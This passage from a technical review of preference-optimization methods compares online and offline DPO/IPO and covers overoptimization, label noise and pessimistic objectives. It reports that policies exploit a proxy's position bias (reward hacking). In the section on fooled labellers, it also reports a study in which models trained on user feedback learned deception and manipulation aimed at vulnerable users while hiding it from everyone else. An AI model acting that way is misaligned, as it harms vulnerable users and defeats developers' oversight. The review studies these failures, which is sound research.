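The online runs therefore received no more gold labels than the offline runs. The two differed in where the responses came from and in the use of a frozen proxy to label them.

Tang and colleagues used four datasets: summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues, its harmlessness dialogues, and public votes from Chatbot Arena. They measured each policy by its win rate on 2,048 prompts against a fixed policy that had trained online with the gold model, with the gold model also as judge. They tuned the offline runs more, trying three learning rates, three strengths of regularization and runs of 4,000 or 20,000 updates, whereas the online runs used one setting and 4,000 updates.

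Online and offline training both overoptimized on all four datasets, with the win rate rising and then falling as KL increased. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL and reached a higher peak on every dataset. The difference was large for summaries and helpfulness and smaller for the other two. Because KL is a poor way to compare training methods, the difference in peaks is stronger evidence than the difference at the same KL.

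This result seems to conflict with the 2025 study by Sun and colleagues, in which online training against a learned reward model did much worse than offline DPO. The studies used different models, losses and judges, so the conflict could have several causes, but the quality of the proxy is a likely one. Tang and colleagues used a proxy that read both responses together before choosing, which allows finer judgments than scoring each one alone. Even this proxy was slightly biased toward one position in the pair, and online training easily exploited the bias. To correct for it, the researchers had to query the proxy with the responses in both orders and use the difference. Fresh responses can therefore help when a frozen proxy labels them, but the proxy must be accurate, and training will still exploit its remaining flaws.

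The experiment also measured how often the proxy agreed with the gold model on responses that the policy wrote during training. Agreement fell as the policy moved away from the recorded pairs. Tang and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why online training overoptimizes too.

### Why the order of the data matters

Online training produces a greater variety of responses than a fixed file contains, which could explain its advantage. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, along with the proxy's labels. Offline training on these pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, apart from small numerical differences, because the starting model, the loss and the data are the same. They then shuffled the pairs and trained again, so the policy saw the same responses and labels, but often long before or after it would have written them itself. Most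 of the advantage disappeared, and shuffled data came close to online training only on Chatbot Arena.

For IPO, the comparisons therefore have to resemble what the policy would write at that point in training, even if the dataset as a whole has good coverage. The match can be approximate. Performance stayed the same when the researchers shuffled the data slightly, and it dropped markedly only with heavier shuffling. A developer could therefore sample a batch of responses, use it for several updates and then sample a new one. How long each batch remains useful probably depends on how fast the policy changes.

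Training on better responses didn't close the gap between offline and online training either. Tang and colleagues used the final online policy, which had a high win rate, to generate both responses in each pair, and labelled the pairs with the gold model. Offline training on these pairs improved only slightly on the starting policy, even after 20,000 updates. In theory, offline IPO should improve on the policy that generated its data, but this assumes that the data cover every possible response. The researchers suspect that their data covered far too few.

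Training on comparisons may add to the problem. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that both responses in a pair can be better than anything the policy currently writes. A pairwise loss can still make the worse one less likely, even though the policy would improve by learning from either. They propose training on absolute scores instead, which give each response its own target. Their method requires a reward model or another source of scores, so a developer with only recorded preferences can't use it directly.

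Tang and colleagues also asked whether offline policies wrote worse responses because they were worse at telling good responses from bad. The proxy ranked responses more accurately than the policies did, but among the offline policies, accuracy correlated little with win rate. The online policies wrote better responses, yet they ranked the recorded pairs no better than chance.

The results were more mixed when the researchers replaced the IPO loss with simple imitation of the better response in each pair. Online training still did better on two datasets, but on Chatbot Arena offline training did about as well or slightly better. Training on shuffled online data now matched online training, so with this loss, coverage could explain the gap. Order may therefore matter only for losses that make rejected responses less likely. These losses can shift probability to responses outside the data,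 and fresh samples reveal such a shift soon after it happens.

The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly with larger policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters, and overoptimization remained. The gap between online training and training on shuffled online data narrowed faster on two of three datasets. The models are small and old by current standards, and given this trend, the order of the data may not matter as much for much larger ones.

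In their last experiment, Tang and colleagues varied which policies wrote the two responses in each pair. Offline training did better when at least one response came from the starting policy than when both came from later, better policies. A large difference in quality between the two responses didn't help on its own. The original dataset was also hard to beat, because the starting policy had trained on its responses and so wrote similar ones. This supports the standard advice to collect comparisons from the model to be trained, but such data match the policy only at the start of training.

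### New labels for the same budget

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) separated the benefit of new responses from that of new labels. The researchers gave small models tasks that a program could score, such as writing 50 tokens with as many different nouns as possible. Ordinary DPO, trained on 50,000 labelled pairs of the starting model's responses, scored 12 on this task. The researchers then used the same pairs to train a reward model, froze it and had it label new responses during training. Training on these newly labelled responses with the same DPO loss raised the score to 33.2. New responses also helped on the three other tasks, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' result.

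Singhal and colleagues then spread the labels over the run. They began with 1,600 correct labels and added between 1,000 and 4,000 during training, depending on the task. After each addition they updated the reward model, which labelled tens of thousands of further responses. On two tasks, this reached a higher reward than methods that used the same number of correct labels at the start, and on the noun task it reached the maximum sooner. It also reached higher rewards than the runs with 50,000 labels on the starting model's responses, although it used at most 5,600 correct labels. Without new labels, the reward model could no longer score the policy's latest responses accurately.

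The timing of label collection seems to matter more than the method of choosing pairs. Singhal and colleagues mostly selected the pairs on which the reward model was least certain, but random selection usually worked about as well. Ibarz and colleagues found no benefit from a similar method, and Christiano and colleagues found that it worsened performance on some tasks. Samples from the current model already contain the behaviour that training has recently encouraged, so random selection will include that behaviour if it is common.

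The policies in these tasks had as few as 125 million parameters, and a program supplied correct labels. The experiments show how quickly a good judge can correct a proxy, but they don't test a judge that makes systematic mistakes.

### Three rounds and a plateau

The formula from the 2022 gold-reward experiment suggests a large benefit from repeated rounds. In one round, the true reward changes by $d(a-b\ln d)$, where $d$ is the square root of KL. Now divide the same total distance into $k$ equal rounds and train a new reward model before each. If each new model is as accurate around the current policy as the first was around the starting policy, the total gain is

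$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k).$$

Fresh labels thus add $b\,d\ln k$ to the gain. With the earlier illustrative values, $a=1$ and $b=0.5$, the gain peaks at 1.36 with one round and 4.08 with three. The KL at the peak rises from 7.4 to about 66.5. The calculation assumes that distances add up across rounds and that every round has as much room for improvement as the first.

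Simulations give a less favorable result. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) reports the first study of overoptimization over repeated rounds, again using a gold reward model as the ground truth. Overoptimization decreased from round to round as the learned reward models came closer to the gold one. But the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and overoptimization never disappeared.

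Developers can start each round from the latest policy or return to the original one and train it against the newest reward model. In the simulations, returning to the original policy was the most robust choice, although it limited the gains from optimization. Restarting keeps the benefit of better labels but discards habits the policy learned from earlier, worse reward models.

### When the reference moves as well

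DPO can pass on earlier errors through its reference policy, because the usual iterated version uses the policy from one round as the reference for the next. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) instead uses the model from the start of training as the reference by default.

Suppose that each round fits its reward $r_t$ exactly. The best policy after round $t$ is then proportional to $\pi_{t-1}e^{r_t/\beta}$, so after $T$ rounds

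$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t(x,y)\right).$$

If only the reference changes and every round reuses the same labels, the rewards are the same each time. $T$ rounds at $\beta$ are then equivalent to one round at $\beta/T$. With a 90% preference and $\beta=0.5$, one round multiplies the odds of the preferred response by 81, and three rounds multiply them by 531,441. The two extra rounds add no information about people's preferences. They move the policy further from where it began and apply any mistake in the labels two more times.

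Fresh labels reduce the effect of chance errors. If the errors in each round are independent, then over nine rounds the true difference between two responses adds up to nine times its size in one round, while the typical total error is only three times as large. A consistent bias also grows ninefold, so fresh labels don't reduce it relative to the true difference.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, analyzed a simple case in which the reference moves and the labels are right. The best answer to a prompt is a single number, and the policy's answers follow a bell curve with initial variance $\sigma_0^2$. After $t$ rounds, the average error and the variance are both $\beta/(\beta+2t\sigma_0^2)$ times their starting values. With $\beta=2$ and $\sigma_0^2=1$, they fall to a half after one round and a tenth after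 nine. The policy approaches the best answer, but its answers also become more alike, so each new batch of comparisons covers a narrower range. The proof assumes that the data still cover every possible answer, which becomes less realistic as the range narrows.

Kim and colleagues also ran a two-round experiment on an 8-billion-parameter model. Before each round, the current policy wrote several responses, and a reward model chose the best to replace the preferred response in the data. The model from the first round beat ordinary DPO on the original data in 52.7% of comparisons, and the model from the second round beat the first-round model in 52.1%. The second-round model beat ordinary DPO in 58.6%, which is more than the other two figures would suggest, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain. They saw no sign of reward hacking, but they changed both the data and the reference model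 before the second round, so the result doesn't show which change mattered.

Fu and Xue (2026) argue in *TPMM-DPO* that an updated reference passes label errors from one round to the next. They ran three rounds of DPO on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After each round, the policy wrote new responses, a larger reward model labelled them, and the researchers reversed a random share of the labels. GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, then compared the policy's responses with those of the starting model. The last column below gives the results of their own method, which uses the averaged weights of earlier policies as the next reference.

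| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, averaged reference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 50.6% | 50.1% | 49.0% | 50.1% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

All three rounds helped when the labels were correct, but with 10% of them reversed, the third round scored 1.8 points lower than the second. That difference is close to the margin of error for 1,000 test prompts, but on prompts from another dataset the win rate fell from 57.4% to 51.1%. Random reversals at this rate weaken the average preference without changing its direction, so the simple calculation predicts slower progress rather than a decline. The decline suggests that the policy fitted individual wrong labels or moved too far from the starting model.

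The bottom row is a rough test of a biased judge. When 70% of labels are reversed, the labels favour the worse response on average. The policy then got worse every round, even though each round used new responses and new labels. Averaging the earlier policies slowed the decline but didn't reverse it.

The large gains from an averaged reference are consistent with Fu and Xue's account, but averaging weights can also improve a model in other ways. They didn't test fresh data with a reference fixed at the starting model, a test that would show how much of the harm comes from moving the reference.

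Other methods update the reference model while training on a fixed dataset. Fu and Xue describe TR-DPO, which updates the reference during a run and was proposed to reduce overoptimization. They also describe sDPO, which trains on one part of the dataset at a time and updates the reference after each, so it doesn't apply the same wrong labels repeatedly. With 10% of labels reversed, sDPO won 61.8% of comparisons, about the same as the best round of iterated DPO with new responses. rDPO, which corrects the loss for the expected rate of wrong labels, won 65.9%. In this test, correcting for label errors helped more than collecting new responses with the same error rate.

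### Responses from a stronger model

If a policy never writes a good answer, labellers who see only its own responses can't choose one. The agents in Montezuma's Revenge faced the same limit. A stronger model can supply better answers, but they may be unlike anything the policy would write.

*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared responses written by the policy with responses written by Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model. Each prompt got five responses from one of the two models, and a reward model paired the best with the worst. The labels were new in both cases, so the only difference was which model wrote the responses.

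A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that had received only supervised training did clearly better when trained on the larger model's responses than on its own. The Zephyr team had started from the same model, which may help explain why Zephyr improved when trained on other models' responses. The researchers attribute the result to the model's limited earlier training, which they say left it less sensitive to unfamiliar responses.

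Models that had already gone through preference training usually did better with their own responses. The figures below are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length.

| Policy | Its own responses | Qwen's responses | Qwen's opening words, completed by the policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.4% | 50.7% | 56.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 48.1% | 46.9% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 68.4% | 65.8% | 71.9% |

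The difference for Gemma-2-2B is negligible on a test of 805 prompts. The choice of outside model matters more. When the responses came from Athene-70B, Gemma-2-9B fell to 57.2%, about 11 points below its result with its own responses.

The last column shows Wang, Li and colleagues' own method, in which Qwen writes only the first few words of each response and the policy completes it. For Gemma-2-9B, an opening of under ten tokens produced most of the rise in reward scores, and the text remained almost as typical of the policy as responses it wrote alone. In one example, the policy on its own declined to describe a specific event but gave a detailed account when the response began with "A few years ago". The researchers tried several opening lengths and learning rates for this method, so tuning may explain part of its lead.

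These results weaken the claim that staleness is the main problem, because the best source of data depends on the policy. They also seem to conflict with Tang and colleagues' finding that a stronger policy's responses barely helped offline training. The two studies used different losses, and their policies differed in size and earlier training, so the conflict remains unexplained. But in both studies, the starting model's familiarity with the responses affected how much it learned from them.

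None of these benchmarks tests whether the reward model that chose the pairs was biased. A stronger model may be better at producing whatever that reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates.

### When the labeller can be fooled

A product's users are the most plentiful source of fresh labels, since they can rate each answer with a thumbs up or down. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models by reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme ways of winning approval, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

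Stale labels can't explain this result, because users were rating what the model currently wrote. More frequent feedback would have rewarded the manipulation sooner. The users were simulated, and the researchers chose how vulnerable to make them, so the experiment shows that feedback can teach targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products.

Targeting also makes the problem hard to notice. Suppose manipulation raises approval from 50% to 100% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable. Overall approval then rises by one percentage point, which looks like an ordinary improvement. A developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations will find two with vulnerable users on average, and has a 13% chance of finding none.

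A smaller bias can have a similar effect over many rounds. Suppose an honest answer has a true reward of 1 and a flattering one 0.6, but labellers overvalue flattery by 0.5, so they treat the flattering answer as worth 1.1. If the policy starts with both answers equally likely and $\beta=0.1$, one exact round of DPO makes the flattering answer 2.7 times as likely as the honest one. After five rounds, with the reference updated to the latest policy each time, it is 148 times as likely, and the average true reward has fallen from 0.80 to about 0.60. In this example, keeping the starting policy as the reference would limit the damage by holding the ratio at 2.7 however many rounds of labels the developer collected, but the policy would still prefer the wrong answer.

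Fresh labels therefore repair two of the three faults in a proxy. They reduce chance error if each round's mistakes are independent, because new comparisons outweigh the chance errors in old ones. They repair wrong extrapolation most directly, because they cover the responses the policy has begun to give. The experiments in Atari and in *D2PO* both support this. The repair lasts only until the policy's responses change again, and simulations suggest that the benefits shrink after about three rounds.

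The harm from biased labels grows with each round, because the policy gets another chance to learn what the labellers mistakenly reward. A developer who suspects such a bias would learn more from a different kind of judge, such as an expert with time to check the facts, than from another round with the same labellers. Objectives that make the policy cautious about responses the preference data covers poorly don't need new labels, but they can't correct this bias either, because the data may cover the wrongly preferred responses well.

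## The case for caution built into the training objective

Fresh labels are expensive, and the original labellers may no longer be available. A fourth view is that developers don't need new labels if the training objective is pessimistic about responses that the data cover poorly. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue that offline training overoptimizes because existing methods use the data badly, rather than because a fixed dataset holds too little information. The data may be enough to identify a good policy, but DPO doesn't favour a well-supported response over one whose high implicit reward rests on a single label or none.

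### Concentrability

A guarantee for a pessimistic method needs a measure of how well the data cover a given policy. *Concentrability* compares the probability of each response under the policy with its probability under whatever produced the data, and averages this ratio over the policy's own responses:

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

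If the reference policy generated the data, KL divergence is the average logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows much less when a policy favors responses that are rare in the data. Suppose $y_1$ makes up 50% of the recorded responses, $y_2$ 49.9% and $y_3$ 0.1%. A policy that always gives $y_1$ has a concentrability of 2, and one that always gives $y_3$ has a concentrability of 1,000, which is 500 times as large. Their KL divergences are 0.7 and 6.9 nats, which differ by a factor of only 10.

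*Single-policy concentrability* is the concentrability of one policy, usually a good one that developers want to match. *All-policy concentrability* is the largest value for any policy that training could produce. If always giving $y_1$ is best, the two values in this example are 2 and 1,000. When the number of comparisons needed is proportional to concentrability, a guarantee based on all policies requires 500 times as many comparisons as one based on the single policy.

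For a language model, the difference determines whether the guarantee is useful. All-policy concentrability is as large as the constant in Song and colleagues' global coverage, which was at least $10^{100}$ in the earlier example of a 100-token response. But a good policy has a concentrability of at most 10 if it never makes a response more than 10 times as likely as the data source does.

A single-policy guarantee means that, with enough comparisons, the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well. If the reference policy generated the data, its concentrability is 1, so the trained policy can't end up much worse than it started. DPO's known guarantees depend instead on all-policy concentrability.

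### χPO's stronger penalty

χPO adds a penalty on concentrability to DPO's KL penalty. Its name comes from the chi-squared ($\chi^2$) divergence, which is the same quantity up to a constant factor and shift. The KL penalty stays because a $\chi^2$ penalty alone can push some probabilities to exactly zero, and the step in DPO's derivation that recovers the reward from the policy then fails.

χPO changes the DPO loss in one place, replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z$ is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. When a response has become much more likely than under the reference model, $z$ is far larger than $\log z$, so the same reward raises the response's probability much less than it would under DPO.

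Suppose a response has a probability of one in a million under the reference, and the learned reward for it is wrongly 1 higher than for every other response. With $\beta=0.1$, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies that probability by about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, so it produces the response about 2.2% of the time. Under χPO's penalty, the multiplier $z$ solves $z+\ln z=11$, which gives about 8.8, so the response appears roughly nine times in a million.

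χPO also clips the difference between a pair's two implicit rewards at a fixed limit. Beyond the limit, the pair has no further effect on training, so the endless drift in the one-pair calculation would stop.

With $n$ comparisons, Huang and colleagues prove that the trained policy's shortfall from any comparison policy $\pi^*$ is, up to a constant, at most

$$V e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^*}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

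Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $V$ bounds the differences between implicit rewards, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies training could produce, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The proof assumes that the reference policy generated the responses, that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that the network can represent the best policy under the combined penalty.

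The factor $e^{2R}$ is 7.4 when $R=1$ but about 22,000 when $R=5$. Huang and colleagues attribute this growth to the Bradley–Terry model and say that all earlier guarantees share it. The bound also requires a value of $\beta$ suited to the concentrability $C^{\pi^*}$, which developers don't know. If they choose $\beta$ without knowing $C^{\pi^*}$, the number of comparisons needed grows with its square.

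This approach also has a proven limit. If people's choices don't follow a single reward, as when they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no method can have a guarantee based only on single-policy concentrability.

### Imitating the preferred responses

A simpler change is to add a supervised term that raises the probability of the preferred responses. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) derive this term from a worst-case argument in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*. For each candidate policy, they look for a reward function that fits the labels reasonably well but scores the policy as low as possible relative to a baseline, and they choose the policy with the best worst-case score. A policy that relies on responses nobody compared gets a low worst-case score, because a reward function can score those responses very low without contradicting any label.

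Nobody can solve this problem directly for a language model. Under certain conditions, however, swapping the order of the maximum over policies and the minimum over rewards leaves the solution unchanged. The inner problem is then the KL-penalized objective from which DPO starts, and its known solution gives

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big],$$

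where $\eta$ sets the strength of the supervised term.

In an earlier example, DPO's loss was the same for a policy that gives the preferred response 40% and the rejected one 4% as for a policy that gives them 5% and 0.5%. The supervised term's $-\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$ is 0.9 for the first policy and 3.0 for the second, so the new loss favours the policy that leaves less probability for unseen responses. A larger $\beta$ wouldn't do this because, as Liu and colleagues point out, $\beta$ only scales the update from each pair, whereas the supervised term changes the update's direction.

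Their guarantee requires the data to cover only the policy used for comparison, and the data can come from any source. But the shortfall grows with the square of their coverage measure, so if that measure doubles, reaching the same accuracy takes 16 times as many comparisons.

The swap also needs a condition close to convexity. Roughly, a model that can represent two reward functions must also be able to represent one at least as good for this purpose as their average. Linear models meet this condition, but the average of two neural networks usually isn't a network of the same size. Huang and colleagues show that the method can lose its single-policy guarantee without convexity, and they conclude that the method isn't enough to prevent overoptimization.

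Liu and colleagues report that adding the term to two Zephyr recipes gave better scores than DPO on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2. They also show that the probability of the preferred responses falls much less with the term, though such a fall is not a reliable sign of reward hacking.

### Distilling several reward models

Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) take a different approach in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They first train a separate reward model on the preference data, then train the policy so that the gap between its implicit rewards matches the gap the reward model predicts. For two responses with a predicted gap of $\Delta r$, the loss is

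$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}-\Delta r\right)^2.$$

This gives each pair a finite target, even if the pair has only one label. If the reward model has learned from similar pairs that the first response should win 90% of the time, $\Delta r$ is 2.2. With $\beta=0.1$, the log-ratios should then differ by 22 nats, and pushing them further apart doesn't lower the loss.

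The reward model could still be wrong, so the pessimistic version uses several reward models and scores a policy by the least favourable one. Suppose three reward models give one response scores of 2, 1.8 and −1, and give another response 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The first response has the higher average, but a pessimistic policy favours the second because its lowest score is 0.8 rather than −1.

Huang and colleagues include this method among those whose guarantees need more restrictive assumptions than χPO's. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, say that its experiments confirmed that combining reward models helps against overoptimization, but they count the separate reward-modelling step as a drawback. The benefit also depends on the models making different mistakes, since a response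 that all of them overrate still gets a high score in the worst case.

### Labels that fade during training

Rashidinejad and Tian designed POWER-DL to address both kinds of chance error in their three-response examples, in which a poor response looks good or a good one looks bad. The first part of the method, POWER, keeps Liu and colleagues' worst-case reward but replaces the KL penalty with *weighted entropy*:

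$$H_w(\pi)=-\sum_y w(y)\,\pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

Entropy is high when a policy spreads its probability over many responses. The recommended weight, $w(y)=1/|y|$, where $|y|$ is the response's length, discourages long answers. The resulting loss compares the two responses' average log-probability per token, adjusts slightly for length, and adds a supervised term on the preferred response. It contains no reference policy, so a response that the data cover well can become common even if the starting model rarely wrote it.

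Like χPO, POWER has a guarantee based on single-policy concentrability, but the data don't have to come from the reference policy. Turning the worst-case problem into a usable loss again requires regularity conditions on the reward models. In the example where a poor response looks good, POWER finds the best available policy as long as the supervised term's weight meets a small minimum, about 0.005 for 1,000 comparisons. In the other example, it still falls short by more than 0.2 because the good response's only label is mistaken.

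For that case, Rashidinejad and Tian let the labels change during training. Each label starts at 1, and every step moves it slightly toward the value at which its pair would stop changing the policy. When all the recorded labels on a pair agree, that value is the policy's current estimate of how likely the preferred response is to win, so this estimate gradually replaces the recorded label.

Their equations for a single pair show how this protects the starting policy. Let $d$ be the gap between the policy's scores for the two responses, $l$ the label, $\mu$ the pair's share of the dataset, $\alpha$ the learning rate and $\gamma$ the speed at which the label changes. When the recorded labels agree,

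$$\frac{dd}{dt}=\alpha\mu\,\big(l-\sigma(d)\big),\qquad \frac{dl}{dt}=-\gamma\,\big(l-\sigma(d)\big).$$

The quantity $d+(\alpha\mu/\gamma)\,l$ therefore stays constant. If training starts at $d=0$ and $l=1$, the gap settles where $d=(\alpha\mu/\gamma)(1-\sigma(d))$ and stays there however long training continues. The policy's preference moves only from 50% to 51% for a rare pair with $\alpha\mu/\gamma=0.1$, but reaches 97% for a pair that is 1,000 times as common.

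The calculation treats each pair in isolation, but $\mu$ is the same for every pair when a dataset compares each response only once. In such a dataset, the method can separate common kinds of response from rare ones only because training on similar pairs moves the policy before a label fades.

Rashidinejad and Tian tested the methods on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models. In two settings, they used existing responses from other models. In the other two, the starting model wrote new responses to the same prompts, and a reward model picked the best and worst. The figures are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length.

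| Method | HelpSteer2, existing responses | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, existing responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 18.5% | 40.9% | 22.5% | 44.2% |
| DPO with supervised term | 18.3% | 39.9% | 19.1% | 46.0% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 42.1% | 13.2% | 44.3% |
| SimPO | 25.4% | 43.2% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| POWER | 29.6% | 43.5% | 23.7% | 46.9% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 47.2% | 27.0% | 49.0% |

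POWER-DL did best in every setting, and its changing labels added 2.0 to 3.6 points to POWER. But pessimism may not explain all of this lead. SimPO, which has no such guarantee, also beat DPO by about 7 points on the existing HelpSteer2 responses. SimPO and POWER both average log-probabilities over a response's length, which may explain part of their advantage.

The supervised term beat DPO in only one of the four settings, which contrasts with the gains that Liu and colleagues reported.

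### PEPO's disjoint subsets

Barla and colleagues developed PEPO, which requires no knowledge of where the data came from. PEPO divides the comparisons into equal, non-overlapping subsets and trains a separate policy on each. Its loss is the DPO loss with a small positive amount added to each implicit reward gap, so a smaller gap is enough to fit a label. To answer a prompt, PEPO gives each response the lowest probability any policy assigns it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to one.

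Suppose one policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 10% and 30%, and another gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. Taking the lowest probability for each response gives 60%, 10% and 5%, which become 80%, 13% and 7% after rescaling. The full method also adjusts for differences in the policies' overall scales. The third response becomes rare even though one policy gave it 30%. A single wrong label on a rare response affects only the policy trained on the subset containing it, so the other policies can keep that response from becoming common. But if a good response loses its only comparison, the lowest probability will be the mistaken one.

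Barla and colleagues prove a single-policy guarantee for the *tabular* case, in which every response has its own parameter. The number of comparisons the guarantee requires grows with the square of the number of possible responses. There are $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens, so the bound is far too loose to apply to a language model.

The theory also calls for many more policies than the experiments used. For one prompt with 20 possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires 32 policies. In a simulation with 20 responses, three worked best, and the language-model experiments used between two and four. The proof therefore explains why the approach could work but doesn't cover the version used in the experiments. The paper lists a guarantee for general models and unknown data sources as an open question.

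The researchers trained small add-on modules on UltraFeedback for several language models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. Llama-3-70B judged each trained model's answers against those of its starting model.

| Starting model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised term |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are between 1.2 and 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to come from the choice of test prompts. But all the runs used the same random seed, so the results don't show how much the scores would vary with different seeds. The supervised-term baseline imitated both preferred and rejected responses, whereas Liu and colleagues imitated only the preferred ones, so the comparison may understate their method's performance.

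### A reference that moves

χPO and the supervised-term method keep the reference policy fixed. TR-DPO, introduced by Gorbatovski and colleagues in 2024, instead updates the reference during training, either by replacing it with the current policy at intervals or by blending the two. Each stage then has its own *trust region*, a limited area around the latest reference.

Updating the reference in stages can help when the starting model rarely gives a good response. With a reward advantage of 1 and $\beta=0.1$, χPO's penalty lets a rare response become only about 8.8 times as likely, so a response that starts at 0.1% stays below 1%. A second stage that uses the new policy as its reference can raise it to several percent. A developer could also choose a larger $\beta$ for each stage, so that the policy moves the same total distance in smaller steps.

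But the second stage also makes a response more likely when the labels wrongly favour it. In the earlier one-pair calculation, a fixed reference and $\beta=0.1$ gave a gap of 29 nats at $t=1{,}000$. Resetting the reference every 100 units of time widens the gap to about 79 nats. Each reset returns both implicit rewards to zero, so DPO's loss again pushes the two responses' probabilities apart as strongly as it did at the start.

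A moving reference limits how far the policy moves in each stage but not in total. Barla and colleagues describe trust regions as a heuristic that can work in practice but isn't proven to protect against overoptimization. Fu and Xue's test is consistent with this, since even their averaged reference didn't stop the decline when most of the labels were wrong.

### When another model wrote the responses

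Many developers train on responses from other companies' models, whose exact probabilities they can't obtain. χPO must then use the reference policy to estimate coverage, and the estimate may be badly wrong.

Barla and colleagues illustrate this with three possible responses. The best one makes up 93% of the data, so a policy that always gives it has a concentrability of about 1.1 relative to the data. The reference policy gives that response a probability of only 0.025%, so the same policy has a concentrability of 4,000 relative to the reference. χPO therefore treats the best-supported response as highly uncertain and chooses a worse one. PEPO finds the best response when it has enough data, because its policies agree on it. When the reference matched the data, both χPO and PEPO beat DPO.

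Rashidinejad and Tian's results follow the same pattern. χPO scored about the same as DPO, or slightly higher, when trained on the starting model's own responses, but 7 to 9 points lower than DPO when trained on existing responses. The starting models also differed between these settings, so the source of the responses may not explain the whole difference. In Barla and colleagues' language-model experiments, χPO improved substantially on the starting models even though other models had written the data, so the method can still work without its guarantee.

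Barla and colleagues argue that the supervised-term method also loses its guarantee in this setting. This claim seems too strong because Liu and colleagues' theorem allows any data source, and the supervised term needs only the recorded responses, not their probabilities. The convexity condition is a more serious weakness.

### Win rates, hacking and long runs

A higher win rate doesn't show that a method reduced reward hacking. χPO's low scores on existing responses could mean that it hacked its proxy or that it was too cautious, because its penalty prevents the policy from adopting good responses that the reference rarely gives. To tell which, researchers would need to track how well the policy fits the labels and how good its responses are throughout training.

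Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, give some further evidence. Rashidinejad and Tian found that SimPO sharply reduced these scores in some settings, while POWER-DL maintained or improved them. A policy that gains on a chat benchmark while losing mathematical ability may have learned to produce answers the judge favors, but it may also have forgotten skills the preference data didn't cover.

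Barla and colleagues provide the most direct evidence about long runs, because they tested the policies after every epoch. DPO's win rate rose during the first few epochs and then fell substantially for every starting model. PEPO's rose and then levelled off, provided it used at least two policies for the 7-billion-parameter models or three for Llama. GPT-4 had labelled the data, but a different model served as the judge.

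Zephyr's scores were still rising after three epochs. Barla and colleagues used the same preference dataset and $\beta=0.1$, and started from similar models, but DPO's performance eventually declined. They trained add-on modules at a different learning rate, so the epoch counts aren't directly comparable. Still, their result makes it more likely that Zephyr's run ended before a decline rather than that its recipe prevented one.

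The individual PEPO policies apparently kept drifting during training. Sampling exactly from their combination means drawing a response from one policy and accepting it more often when the others also give it a high probability. As training continued, the acceptance rate fell toward zero, and one evaluation took about 80 hours. For the main experiments, the researchers instead used the lowest probability that any policy gave each token, which cut the time to about 1.25 hours on the same type of hardware. The falling acceptance rate suggests that the policies grew further apart, and that PEPO removed much of the damage only when it combined them.

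The scores for χPO and the supervised term come from their best epochs, so they don't show whether either method would prevent a late decline. Barla and colleagues say that early stopping can't solve the problem, because developers can't monitor response quality during training and validation loss is a poor guide to when to stop. The second claim fits the earlier evidence. But checking saved versions of the policy would often be practical, since testing an 8-billion-parameter model took them about 30 minutes on their faster hardware, compared with 3.6 hours to train one policy for one epoch.

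### Caution cannot correct a shared bias

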